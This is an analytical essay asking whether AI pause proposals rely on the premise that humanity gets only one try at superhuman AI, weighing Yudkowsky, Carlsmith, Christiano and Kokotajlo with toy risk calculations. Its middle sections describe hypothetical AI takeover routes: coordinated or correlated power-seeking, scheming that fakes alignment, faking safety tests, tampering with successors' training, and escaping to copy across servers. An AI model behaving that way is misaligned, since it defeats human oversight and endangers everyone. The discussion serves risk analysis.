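# Do calls for an AI moratorium depend on the premise that humanity gets only one try?

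## The one-try premise and the three kinds of pause

An AI moratorium is a halt, by agreement or law, to building the most capable AI systems. Two calls for one reached a wide public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signers asked AI companies to stop training their largest new systems for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for some twenty years, wrote in TIME that six months was not enough and that the world should halt such training indefinitely. Companies have meanwhile published a different kind of promise, to hold back a system if it turns out to be dangerous before they have the safeguards for it.

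Yudkowsky calls for a halt largely because, if a superhuman system turned on people and won, nobody would be left to find out what had gone wrong and build a better one. Other researchers doubt how strong this argument is, since people can learn a good deal from weaker systems that fail in smaller ways. If people can survive an AI failure and learn from it, is there still a reason to stop?

### The premise, and ordinary engineering

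Most engineering runs on failure. A bridge comes down, investigators trace the collapse to a joint, and the next bridge has a better joint. A programmer runs a program, sees it crash, rewrites a line and runs it again, perhaps forty times in an afternoon. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, calls this a luxury and thinks that engineers and programmers would achieve far less without it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

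The one-try premise is the claim that once AI systems are able to disempower humanity, nobody can correct a severe enough failure afterwards, so things must go right the first time. To disempower humanity means to take control of the future out of human hands, whether by killing everyone or in some milder way. Yudkowsky puts the premise more bluntly in TIME: "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead."

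The amount of damage does not determine whether a failure can be corrected. A bridge collapse can kill hundreds of people, but engineers can still learn from it. The loss of Viking 1 hurt nobody, but it was final. Viking 1 was an American lander that had worked on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, its controllers sent it new software for managing the battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything from Earth, including a repair. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay opens with this case because the error destroyed the mechanism for recovering from errors. With AI, that mechanism would be people who still have enough control over their machines and institutions to switch something off and think about what happened.

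A failure is recoverable if people can still notice it, repair the damage and learn from it. It may still be dreadful. If an AI system helped somebody start an epidemic that killed a million people, the failure would be recoverable as long as the survivors could work out the system's part in it and prevent the next one.

It also matters who can recover from a failure, because the one-try premise concerns humanity at large. In the early 1990s NASA lost Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. Propellant vapours had probably leaked into the feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The mission's managers got no second attempt, but everyone else could learn from the postmortem, and Yudkowsky himself notes that the project was not a single try for humanity at large.

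The premise is narrower than it can sound. Yudkowsky grants that people could survive a mistake with superintelligence and that they learn from weaker systems beforehand, but he denies that they will learn enough. Some critics have taken him to be denying much more, and people have argued for years over what "one try" means.

### Frontier models, alignment and tries

The systems at issue are produced by training runs, in which a large cluster of specialised chips adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, over weeks or months, until the model performs well on the text and tasks its makers give it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests the total amount of computation in a run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is. This is why people who draft pauses often propose limits on computing power, since they can count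 chips and electricity in advance but can't measure capability until the model exists.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the frontier model that the signers of the 2023 letter had in mind. Models keep getting more capable, so a rule that sets its threshold at a particular model covers more systems over time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion.

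Alignment is harder to define, and people use the word for several things. The most useful definition here comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). If an AI system is powerful enough to take over the world, whether it does so depends on how it makes choices. Alignment, in Carlsmith's sense, is the work of getting the way it makes those choices sufficiently right.

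His account also includes the idea of a critical try, the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, so that safety depends on their not trying. It might involve one system or many. Carlsmith adds that people won't necessarily know a critical try is under way, and that passing it may not be enough, since somebody can later build a stronger system that also has to be safe.

A partial try is building or deploying a system whose worst failure would still leave people able to correct it and try again. Yudkowsky thinks the lethal danger comes from systems smarter than humans, so even on his view the release of GPT-4 was presumably a partial try. Much of the evidence about AI safety comes from partial tries, and some of the hardest disagreements are about how far their lessons apply to a critical try.

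### Three things people mean by a pause

An indefinite halt is a stop to frontier AI development with no end date. Yudkowsky's version is the best known and among the most sweeping. He called for an end to all new large training runs worldwide, including those by governments and militaries, and for the shutdown of the large chip clusters used for them. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, to be lowered over the years as algorithms become more efficient. States would track every chip sold and be willing, as a last resort, to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He considered one exception, for narrow systems that work only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated things.

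An indefinite halt need not be permanent. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, along with strong public buy-in. A ban with release conditions like these is still indefinite, because nobody can say when they will be met, or whether they ever will.

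A timed pause is a stop with a stated length. The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months and covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signers wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders, and joined by every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. It also conceded that the wider reforms on its list, such as new regulators and liability rules, would take longer than six months; the pause was meant to get them started.

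In an if-then pause, work continues for now, but a developer or regulator commits to stop if a stated capability or event appears before stated safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea in 2023, set out the template in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. In his example, a model can advise a person with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic biological or chemical weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so well that terrorists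 would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not do both should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy. The test result or event that starts such a pause is its trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish a framework of this type, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic originally committed to pausing if its protections were not ready in time, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reads its February 2026 rewrite as basically giving up on hard commitments. If he is right, Karnofsky's template is now stricter than Anthropic's policy.

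| Proposal | What stops | What starts the stop | How long it lasts | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article in TIME, March 2023 | All new large training runs worldwide, and the large chip clusters that host them | A decision by governments, now | No end date | Yudkowsky named no condition; he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more |
| Open letter of the Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Agreement among the companies, at once, or a government moratorium if they are slow | At least six months | The end of the period; the signers wanted new rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but did not say that the pause must last until such rules exist |
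| Typical if-then commitment, after Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment | Deployment of the model concerned and, if need be, its storage and further development | Evidence that a model has the stated capability, or is close to it, while safeguards are missing | As long as the safeguards are missing | The safeguards are in place |

The three kinds of pause are quite different, so they probably don't all need the same justification. Yudkowsky's halt would begin immediately and might outlast everyone now working on AI. An if-then pause might last two weeks, and it would never begin if no model reached the trigger.

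### Necessary premises and sufficient ones

A premise is necessary for a conclusion if the conclusion loses its support without it. A premise is merely sufficient with others if together they support the conclusion but a different set of premises would support it too. People say "the argument depends on this" in both cases, but refuting the premise leaves the conclusion unsupported only if the premise is necessary.

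Doctors might stop a drug trial because several volunteers have fallen gravely ill. If some of the damage is permanent and more volunteers are about to take the drug, that is a good argument for stopping. But the doctors would probably stop even if every patient were certain to recover after a miserable month, so the decision doesn't depend on the damage being permanent.

One comparison is with the highly contagious virus in Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, which somebody designs to stop human ageing. (He uses it to make a different point, about which projects a sensible engineer refuses to start.) The case for forbidding even one small release depends heavily on nobody being able to reverse it. If a signal could reliably switch off every copy, a careful trial on volunteers might be reasonable, and anybody who still wanted a total ban would need a different argument.

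Which of these a given AI pause resembles is an open question. A critic who shows that AI failures are recoverable refutes the case for a pause only if that case depends on the one-try premise. If the pause is like the drug trial, the critic has removed one argument for it but has not shown that the pause is unjustified.

Supporters can make the opposite mistake of treating the one-try premise as enough by itself. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of sipping from a new bottle of water. You are making a critical try with respect to whether the water contains deadly poison, and if it does, you won't learn from the experience. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. An argument from one try to a halt therefore needs at least two more premises, that failure is reasonably likely and that halting would make it less so. Yudkowsky does supply the first, which needs its own evidence. He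 expects that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everybody dies.

Another difficulty is that people can support the same proposal with different arguments, which may not all need the same premises. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the signers of its letter did not all agree with it completely. One signer might have been worried about extinction and another about propaganda and lost jobs, and the first signer's argument could require the one-try premise while the second's did not use it at all. Whether the six-month pause needs the premise depends on whether any good argument for six months works without it, regardless of what the pause's most alarmed supporter believed.

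## The separate claims inside the premise

People who say that "we only get one try" at superhuman AI usually mean several things at once. The phrase covers at least five claims, and any of them could be true while another is false:

- (a) Some AI failure would be irretrievable, meaning that nobody could correct it afterwards.
- (b) Such a failure is likely.
- (c) Transfer from partial tries is too weak. (Transfer is how far lessons from partial tries hold for the critical try.)
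- (d) Nobody will know when the critical try is happening.
- (e) Events will move too fast for anyone to correct a mistake.

Strictly speaking, the one-try premise is only the claim about irretrievability. People tend to read the other four claims into it because they make it frightening, and a critic who refutes one of them can easily believe that the whole premise has been refuted.

### Irretrievable but unlikely failures

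Irretrievability alone is no cause for alarm. Carlsmith illustrates this for one person with a bottle of water, and for all of humanity with scientists who want to run a small experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. But that is no reason to cancel it, because the evidence indicates that such experiments don't set off eruptions.

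One reader of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* questioned whether calling AI a one-shot extinction problem adds anything to calling it an extinction problem, since extinction is always irreversible, whatever causes it. Another reader replied that a try is critical if the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. If a mission to deflect an asteroid misses and there is time to launch a second, the asteroid has set a deadline, but the first launch was not a critical try. A shield close to the Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could find out whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Launching a superintelligence resembles using the shield, because the system could stop people from ever launching another.

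This doesn't settle how likely disaster is. Carlsmith changes the volcano example so that the evidence is murkier and the scientists put the chance of disaster at 10%. They should obviously not go ahead, but the volcano may be perfectly safe whatever they do, in which case their skill makes no difference. He thinks some AI tries might be like this. Developers might be unsure whether a system is scheming, which means pretending to be aligned in order to get power later, and have no idea how to remove scheming, yet avoid disaster because their training methods happen not to produce it. So disaster could be unlikely even if transfer is weak. It could also be likely even if partial tries teach everything anyone needs, because a company in a hurry might ignore the lessons.

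The claims about warning and speed bear on whether a failure is irretrievable. Another reader explained the connection using control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems on course. Operators can recover a system if they notice it drifting and can correct it faster than it drifts. Viking 1 lost the only channel through which operators could correct it. On Mars Observer, vapour built up for months without any sensor detecting it. With enough warning and time, people could make many fatal failures recoverable.

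Warning may be hard to get, partly because there may be no definite moment to warn about. Carlsmith notes that each AI system in a series might have a slightly better chance of succeeding at a takeover attempt than the one before. Nobody could then identify the model with which the critical try began.

### Four ways AI systems could be able to take over

An irretrievable failure of this kind can happen only if AI systems become strong enough to win. Carlsmith calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that AI systems would succeed if they tried to kill or disempower all humans. A critical try occurs the first time any of them has such an advantage. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, some of which people have a better chance of avoiding than others.

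With a unilateral advantage, one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other. Many stories of AI doom feature an agent like this. Carlsmith thinks it isn't obvious that one will ever exist, and that people should work to make sure none does. They would have to keep the rest of the world well defended, and power widely spread, so that no single agent could beat everyone else. This would be difficult if an agent could improve or copy itself very quickly. Carlsmith counts copies as one agent if they share an origin and work towards the same results in the world, so a million copies of one model might be a single agent.

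Keeping each agent in check will probably require other AI agents. A company that has to fend off a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent defender, and a country facing an army run by AI may need one of its own. These defenders add to the power that AI systems would have if they all joined forces. A group of agents has a coordination advantage if its members are able to coordinate and could take over together. Armies in many countries are already in roughly this position. Carlsmith suggests that people could prevent AI agents from gaining this advantage by relying more on tools whose behaviour they can verify and less on agents for protection, or by denying the agents any private channel for conspiring. Both look difficult when the agents are far smarter than their supervisors. He expects some group to have this advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

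Agents might not need to coordinate. They have a short-term correlation advantage if humanity would lose control when enough of them sought power in harmful ways within a short period, each for its own reasons. The risk would be negligible if they all had to act at the same instant, but a war or a natural disaster could give many agents the same opportunity at once, and one agent's visible revolt could tempt others to join. Cutting communication between agents would not prevent this, so Carlsmith considers this kind of critical try even harder to avoid than the kind that depends on coordination.

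A long-term correlation advantage is the same advantage spread over a longer period. It would be more dangerous, since incidents wouldn't have to happen as close together to cause disaster, but it is easier to prevent, because people have more time to deal with each one. Suppose one agent escapes from its developer and copies itself across server farms, and an unrelated agent does the same in another country. People may have the first agent back under control before the second starts to spread if the escapes are six months apart, but they may well not if the escapes are only a few days apart.

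A person can therefore reasonably hope that no single AI will ever be able to defeat humanity and still expect a critical try. The two correlation cases also complicate the idea of a single failure, because people might be able to recover from each incident on its own but not from all of them together.

### The first critical try in the List of Lethalities

People have argued most over point 3 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He writes that developers must get alignment right the first time they operate an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. If humanity could instead go back four years every time an AI destroyed the galaxies, he thinks people would work out within a hundred years which ideas really worked.

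According to the same passage, people can first gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but once the systems are powerful enough, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors." The second claim is that we couldn't recover from such errors. By itself, it doesn't settle how useful the earlier information is.

Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic about that in other points on the list. In point 10 he argues that developers can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so whatever alignment they achieve in safe conditions has to hold up in very different, dangerous ones. In point 13 he argues that many problems won't appear in time. One problem he expects of superintelligence is that an AI might deliberately behave well to deceive its makers. If this problem is about midway in the order in which the problems appear, then around half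 of them will first appear after AI systems have begun to deceive people.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. His first complaint was that Yudkowsky often equivocates between the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

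Christiano also thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity. He doubts there will be strong agreement about the danger before it arrives, and he sees a good chance that the catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. He expects the world to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, possibly months. But he thinks Yudkowsky's picture of sudden doom from one failure is unrealistic, because less powerful systems would already have changed the world or done serious harm. He also thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong to expect sharp jumps in capability, and too confident about how hard alignment will be. The two agree that a failure could be final and could come with little warning, but Christiano disagrees outright with Yudkowsky about transfer.

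Part of Christiano's reasoning is that developers train AI systems continuously as intelligence gradually increases, so no method has to make one leap from weak systems to strong ones. Researchers, he says, already have small-scale models of alignment failures to work on, and they can study deception in advance too. He thinks Yudkowsky's argument about the order of problems changes little, because people die if they fail to solve deception and can study the problems hidden behind it if they succeed.

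Christiano is more worried about whether anyone will use the lessons. A company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve alignment before it's too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. If he is right, humanity could fail a critical try even though it was capable of passing.

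### Yudkowsky's reply, and the Maginot Line

In his May 2026 essay on irretrievability, Yudkowsky says he never claimed that people must get everything right from pure theory. He accuses AI companies and some safety researchers of going to great lengths to misunderstand him.

Yudkowsky uses Viking 1 to answer people who trust in a recovery plan. Its engineers had planned to make repairs by radio, and one of those repairs lost them the lander. He compares such a plan to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't remove its weight, so the plane falls if they fail. He makes the same argument about the idea that several superintelligences would police one another. The scheme might work, but if it failed badly enough, there would still be no second attempt.

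Mars Observer bears more directly on whether earlier lessons transfer. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics almost exactly, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but none of this faithfully reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky concedes that the earlier lessons helped, since without them the probe would have failed much sooner, but they weren't enough. He adds that AI developers understand the inside of their models far less well than NASA understood space.

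His third case is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929 with the lessons of the First World War in mind. The French generals left a gap at the Ardennes, a heavily forested region, because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. The French had learned from experience, but some of what they learned was wrong. The invasion was gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but France had no time between battalions to build a better line.

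Yudkowsky thinks the problem is worse with AI, because the system under test can reason about its own situation. You can't find out whether somebody can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a clever thief would return the ten. This seems a better argument for weak transfer than the probe or the forts, since neither of those could choose to perform well in a test and badly afterwards.

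### Learning something and learning enough

In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, readers revisited Christiano's old complaint and argued about whether it had been fair. One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared the dispute to a conversation in which Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and Bob replies that she is downplaying how selling paintings brings in money. The defender's point was that everybody agrees partial tries teach people something, so Christiano had answered a question nobody was asking.

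Another reader replied that the disagreement is then about how much transfer there is, and that nothing in the essay could determine the amount. That seems right. Yudkowsky picked his three cases because they ended in failure, so they show that good preparation sometimes falls short, but not how often. Carlsmith, by contrast, mentions the moon landing, which people got right the first time. In his view, people generally manage such things by practising where the stakes are lower and the conditions are similar enough. He says that whether this is possible with AI is a separate question from whether there will be a critical try.

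The researcher Sam Marks, who had made a complaint like Christiano's in 2022, restated in the same discussion his position that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. People can change that probability substantially by first studying weaker AI systems, using them to strengthen the world's defences, and getting useful research out of them. How much this work helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting such work to be useful.

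The war analogy also drew criticism. One reader pointed out that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins. Germany's plan for 1940 also had to work the first time, and it did. If about half of those who get a single try at a war succeed, having a single try is no reason to expect defeat. Yudkowsky can still use the Maginot Line to show that a long campaign full of recoverable setbacks can end in a final loss. To show that the loss is likely, he needs a reason to think humanity would be in France's position. For that he relies on other arguments, chiefly that the opponent would be much smarter and that nobody understands it well.

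The same reader doubted that an AI attempting a takeover would also get only one try. People might stop one attempt and fail to take lasting measures against the next, so AIs could get several tries at a takeover that humanity must prevent every time.

### First try or last try

Some critics think "first try" is the wrong name. AI systems are already fairly general, and people have had plenty of practice aligning ones too weak to overthrow anybody. On this view, the system that disempowered humanity would be the last in a long series of tries. Humans might not even be the ones making that last try, since AI would be doing so much of the research by then.

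This is a fair point about wording, although "last" is accurate only if the try fails, because people who succeed can go on to build something stronger. The new name also doesn't settle whether lessons from earlier tries transfer, since the last try in a series may or may not resemble the ones before it.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested treating "first" as a matter of degree. If ten identical space capsules have already carried astronauts to the International Space Station and back, an eleventh flight with a different crew is hardly a first try. Launching a rocket into orbit would certainly be one if nothing had ever reached even the edge of space. Kokotajlo places the critical try with AI between these two cases, some way from the capsule flight towards the rocket launch. A new model usually differs from the last one in several ways that nobody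 has thoroughly tested together. Unlike a rocket, it may also be smart enough to tell a test from the real thing.

Others expect the differences between one model and the next to stay manageable. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point review of Yudkowsky's list, argues that the alignment methods used on OpenAI's GPT-3 don't have to work on the much later GPT-5.4, because developers only have to get from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, and so on. This is a serious objection to the idea of a single enormous leap. One reply was that danger need not grow as steadily as capability. Two models in a row might seem harmless, but after another equal-sized improvement, a third might be just good enough to fake its safety tests and tamper with the training of its successors. Small steps make the lessons from each model more relevant to the next, but they don't guarantee that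 every step is equally safe.

Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI would help to build the next and any of them might go wrong. He would give humanity about a two-in-three chance if there were only one try and no problem worse than people's usual optimism about their own projects. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of passing both is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so failure is more likely than success. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and, above all, the race between companies, he puts the chance of failure under the companies' current plans at 80% or 90%. His overall estimate of doom is lower because governments might agree on good rules.

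These are one forecaster's judgements. The multiplication also assumes that nothing people learn from the first try helps with the second, so someone who thinks many of the lessons carry over would expect better odds. Still, it shows how repeated tries can turn a modest risk into a large one, even if no single try is especially hard. Another reader similarly pointed out that if independent tries continue forever, some failure is certain unless the risk of each one shrinks quickly enough. Marks and Kokotajlo both expect the dangerous tries to end eventually, either in catastrophe or because AI systems become able to handle the problem reliably from then on.

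Kokotajlo sees two ways to make a critical try less dangerous. Developers can run very realistic tests beforehand that the AI can't recognize as tests, so the try is no longer really the first of its kind. Or they can add layers of monitoring and give AI systems incentives to cooperate, so a failure is less likely to be catastrophic. The first approach improves transfer, and the second makes failures more recoverable.

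### The strong and weak many-tries views

"We will get many tries" is as ambiguous as the slogan it is meant to rebut. The strong many-tries view is that no single AI failure would be beyond recovery, which denies claim (a). Someone might hold this view because they expect power to stay spread among many people and systems, so that the rest could always contain the one that went wrong. Carlsmith's analysis gives this some support for individual agents, but much less for groups of them. The view is reassuring only if it also rules out failures that are recoverable individually but fatal in combination.

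The weak many-tries view is that a critical try will come, but we will learn enough from partial tries to pass it. This contradicts claim (c). Christiano comes close to this view, although he says we mostly don't know how hard alignment will be and might fail even if it turns out to be easy.

Different evidence would support each view. If an AI system escaped and its developers caught it, that would give some support to the strong view by showing that people can recover from an escape of that size. It would support the weak view only if people learned something from it that still held for much more capable systems. The weak view is consistent with the one-try premise, because people who hold it agree that a severe enough failure would be final but expect people to have learned how to avoid one by the time one is possible.

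## How to test whether a pause proposal needs the premise

A pause proposal needs the one-try premise if nothing else supports what it demands. To find out, take the premise away, put a rival view in its place, and see how much of the argument is left. There are six steps:

1. Write the demand out in full: what has to stop, when, for how long, and what would lift the stop (the release condition).
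2. List the reasons its authors give, as separate arguments.
3. Replace the premise with the weak many-tries view, that a critical try will come but partial tries teach enough to pass it. Then replace it with the strong view, that no single AI failure would be beyond recovery.
4. Ask, for each view, whether the demand still follows, follows in a weaker form, or fails.
5. Check whether any other stated reason is enough alone.
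6. Check whether the proposal needs the opposite premise, that people can recover from failures and learn from them.

"Pause AI" is too vague to test, because an argument can justify a pause without justifying one that is worldwide or lasts thirty years. Without the premise that humanity gets only one try, an argument may still support some kind of pause but not the proposed length or the condition for ending it.

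The weak view is compatible with the premise and contradicts only the pessimism about transfer that usually comes with it. If a demand fails under the weak view, it depends on the assumption that transfer is weak, so a critic should argue about transfer. If it survives the weak view but fails under the strong one, it depends on the premise itself.

People can easily forget to check whether a proposal depends on the opposite premise, that humanity gets more than one try. A rule that calls for a stop after a serious accident depends on someone surviving to order the stop, so it offers no protection if the first serious accident kills everyone.

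### A pause on virus research

A moratorium from another field is a good practice case, because the government that imposed it wrote down what it wanted and why. On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other microbes new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread between mammals through the air. It did not cover tests on naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. Officials encouraged scientists who already had funding, from the government or elsewhere, to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

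The pause began immediately, and its release condition was a new federal policy on funding such research. Officials aimed to have one in less than a year, but the pause lasted until 2017. Because the release condition determined the pause's actual length, it would have been a mistake to test the proposal as a one-year pause.

The U.S. Government (2014) explained its reasons in a question-and-answer document that November. Safety incidents at federal laboratories that year had made officials reconsider whether the benefits of these experiments were worth the risks. The three kinds of virus can spread easily through the air and could cause a pandemic. Officials wanted a full review before funding more of the experiments, and the October statement added that the review should compare them with potentially safer ways of learning the same things.

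For viruses, the one-try premise would be that a single escape could do irreparable damage. The government warned only that a pandemic could have serious consequences for health, security and the economy, which describes a disaster that people live through.

On the weak view, an escape that ends everything is possible, but laboratories learn from smaller accidents how to prevent it. The pause still follows, since some smaller accidents had just happened and officials wanted time to decide how to respond. It also follows on the strong view, because a pandemic that kills millions of people before it ends is bad enough to justify delaying a small number of experiments for a year. The National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, had at first identified 18 ongoing projects that might fall under the pause. The laboratory incidents are probably a sufficient reason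 for the pause even without the claim that humanity couldn't recover from an escape, because they suggested that earlier estimates of the risk had been too low.

The pause depends slightly on the opposite premise, that humanity gets more than one try. A review is worth waiting for only if people can learn something from it, and the incidents that prompted this one were mild enough to study. The pause's limited scope also fits recoverable harm better, since someone who expected a single escape to end humanity would hardly have made the pause voluntary for privately funded work.

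The result could be different if the government had called for a permanent, worldwide ban on the same experiments. On the strong view, supporters would have to show that avoiding some recoverable pandemics was worth giving up whatever the research could ever contribute to vaccines and early warning. They might succeed, but the argument would be much harder, and some of them would probably settle for strict licensing. The one-try premise would make the ban far easier to defend.

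### Two usual errors

One common mistake is to judge people's motives instead of their arguments. Even if an official who worked on the 2014 pause had privately believed that an escaped virus would wipe out humanity, the public case for the pause wouldn't have depended on that belief. Critics of an AI pause make this mistake when they infer what a proposal depends on from the fact that its best-known supporter expects everyone to die. Supporters make it when they dismiss an objection because the person raising it works for an AI company.

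A proposal that doesn't need the premise can still be wrong. The funding pause clearly doesn't need it, but may still have been a bad policy. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* quoted the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch calling the pause "really excellent news", but also reported that it left many researchers unsure how to proceed. If the delay held up a useful vaccine, that would count against the pause whether or not a pandemic can be final. The test identifies which objections would matter if they were true, but finding out whether they are true takes separate research.

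### An illustration with invented numbers

The test shows only whether a demand follows, but arguments for a pause usually get stronger or weaker by degrees. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates this, though it is not a forecast.

Suppose nine partial tries come before one critical try. If people learned nothing from the partial tries, they would have a 50% chance of failing the critical one. Each partial try cuts that risk by a share *t*, which measures transfer. After nine of them the risk is

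0.5 × (1 − *t*)⁹.

With no transfer, the risk stays at 50%. It falls to 31.5% if each partial try removes 5% of the remaining risk, and to 2.0% if each removes 30%.

If a halt comes just before the critical try, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year of the halt, then a six-month halt reduces the risk by about 5% and a thirty-year halt reduces it by about 96%.

| Share of the risk that each partial try removes (*t*) | No halt | Six-month halt | Thirty-year halt |
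|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 31.5% | 29.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 11.6% | 11.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.09% |

Every row contains exactly one critical try, so the one-try premise is true throughout the table. But the thirty-year halt removes 48 percentage points of risk in the top row and fewer than two in the bottom row. Someone who accepts the premise therefore still needs to estimate how much transfer there is to judge whether a long halt is worthwhile. Even the reduction in the bottom row would prevent roughly 150 million expected deaths if failure means that everyone dies, and a person could reasonably think that worth a long wait.

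The six-month halt does little in any row because, at 10% a year, half a year of research doesn't add much. A supporter of a short pause needs to either assume faster progress or give another reason for the pause.

One such reason is that people need time to learn from each try. Suppose that *t* would be 0.3 if developers studied each failure properly, but rushing halves it to 0.15. The risk at the critical try then rises from 2.0% to 11.6%. If a six-month gap after each partial try is enough to prevent this, nine gaps take four and a half years and keep the risk at 2.0%, even if nobody does other safety research during them. If developers instead rush through the nine partial tries and then halt for four and a half years just before the critical try, the risk falls only to 7.2%.

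So people who are optimistic about transfer have their own reason to slow down, which a committed pessimist can't use. If *t* is zero, there is no transfer for haste to reduce, and the gaps are useful only for whatever research people do in them. This case for gaps therefore depends on the opposite premise, that there are lessons to learn.

The calculation leaves out a great deal. It assumes that people learn equally from every partial try, but they might learn nothing from the last few if the systems have begun to behave well only when tested. If they learn nothing from the last three of the nine tries, the risk at *t* = 0.3 is 5.9% instead of 2.0%. People can also learn the wrong thing, as the French generals did, which could raise the risk. There may be more than one critical try, as Kokotajlo expects. With two independent critical tries, the 2.0% becomes 4.0%, and the 50% becomes 75%.

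It also assumes that research continues at the same rate for thirty years without any new systems to study, which people who say that pausing stops the learning would dispute. And it leaves out rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an economic model with one leading developer and one follower, and finds that a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Doubling the time AI takes to progress from fully automating software engineering to outclassing the best human experts hardly changes this figure, partly because the model sets the follower's catch-up time at 12 months in both cases.

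Finally, the table leaves out the harm that partial tries do and the downsides of waiting. It is also no use to someone who holds the strong many-tries view, because it covers only a kind of failure they think impossible. Their case for or against a pause has to rest on recoverable harms.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a decision can't be undone and more information may arrive later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher solved it in 1974, and Claude Henry independently reached the same result that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the problem with a piece of land that people can preserve or develop in either of two periods. Development is permanent, and people won't know whether it is worthwhile until the second period.

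Take a valley that a government might dam, again with invented numbers. There is an even chance that in the long run the dam will be worth 60 million dollars more than the untouched valley, or 40 million less. Officials who decide now on the average see a gain of 10 million and build. Officials who wait build only if the news is good, so they have an even chance of gaining 60 million and otherwise lose nothing, which is worth 30 million on average. The 20 million difference is the option value of waiting. In general it is

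E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]),

where *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the later benefits of keeping the valley and of having the dam, and E means the average over what might happen. This can't be negative, since someone who will know the better choice can always do at least as well as someone who has to guess. The result doesn't depend on the officials being cautious by temperament.

The theorem doesn't prove that officials should wait. If the dam would earn more than 20 million in the meantime, they should build it now. The argument also applies only if people learn something by waiting. Fisher says that the option to postpone is valuable only for that reason, and the OECD lists the opportunity to gather information as a third requirement, besides uncertainty and irreversibility. If people would know no more about AI after waiting thirty years, this kind of argument doesn't support waiting.

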